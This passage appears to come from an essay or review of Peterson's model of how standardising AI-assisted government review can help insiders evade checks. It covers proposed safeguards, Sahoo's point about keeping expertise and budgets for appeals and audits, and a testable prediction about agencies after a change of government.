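Some standardisation makes the system safer because it exposes open abuse, but beyond a certain point it mostly helps insiders learn what will get past the checks. In Peterson's model, records that let courts and journalists see what happened always reduce the risk, while making checks easier for insiders to predict always increases it. Reforms usually combine the two, but Peterson separates them.

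He proposes that governments limit how many versions of a plan officials may test, separate the people who evaluate plans from those who carry them out, and make appeals fast enough to reverse an abuse before it takes effect. If such measures halved the exposure in the example, the chance of quiet abuse would fall from 59 to 39 per cent under full standardisation, and from 26 to 18 per cent if AI handled only a fifth of decisions. Safeguards therefore reduce the risk more as AI handles more decisions, but they tend to arrive late, because AI saves money quickly while independent staff and new legal powers take years to establish.

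Peterson also finds that a later democratic government may repair only part of what it inherits, because it is expensive to rebuild a system that many services depend on. This is the best argument for designing protections before a government expands its use of AI. Sahoo adds that appeals and audits work only while somebody has the expertise to use them, and proposes giving the bodies responsible for prevention budgets that cannot be drained in a crisis. His advice is sensible even if one doubts his simulation.

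Peterson's paper contains no data, and its main result depends on its assumptions. He acknowledges that full standardisation could be safer than the table suggests if standard criteria also cleared up much of the legal ambiguity that officials exploit. He predicts that, after a change of government, agencies that rely more on standardised AI review will approve a larger share of the decisions opponents contest than similar agencies that rely on it less. To test this, researchers could start recording those shares now, before the next election.
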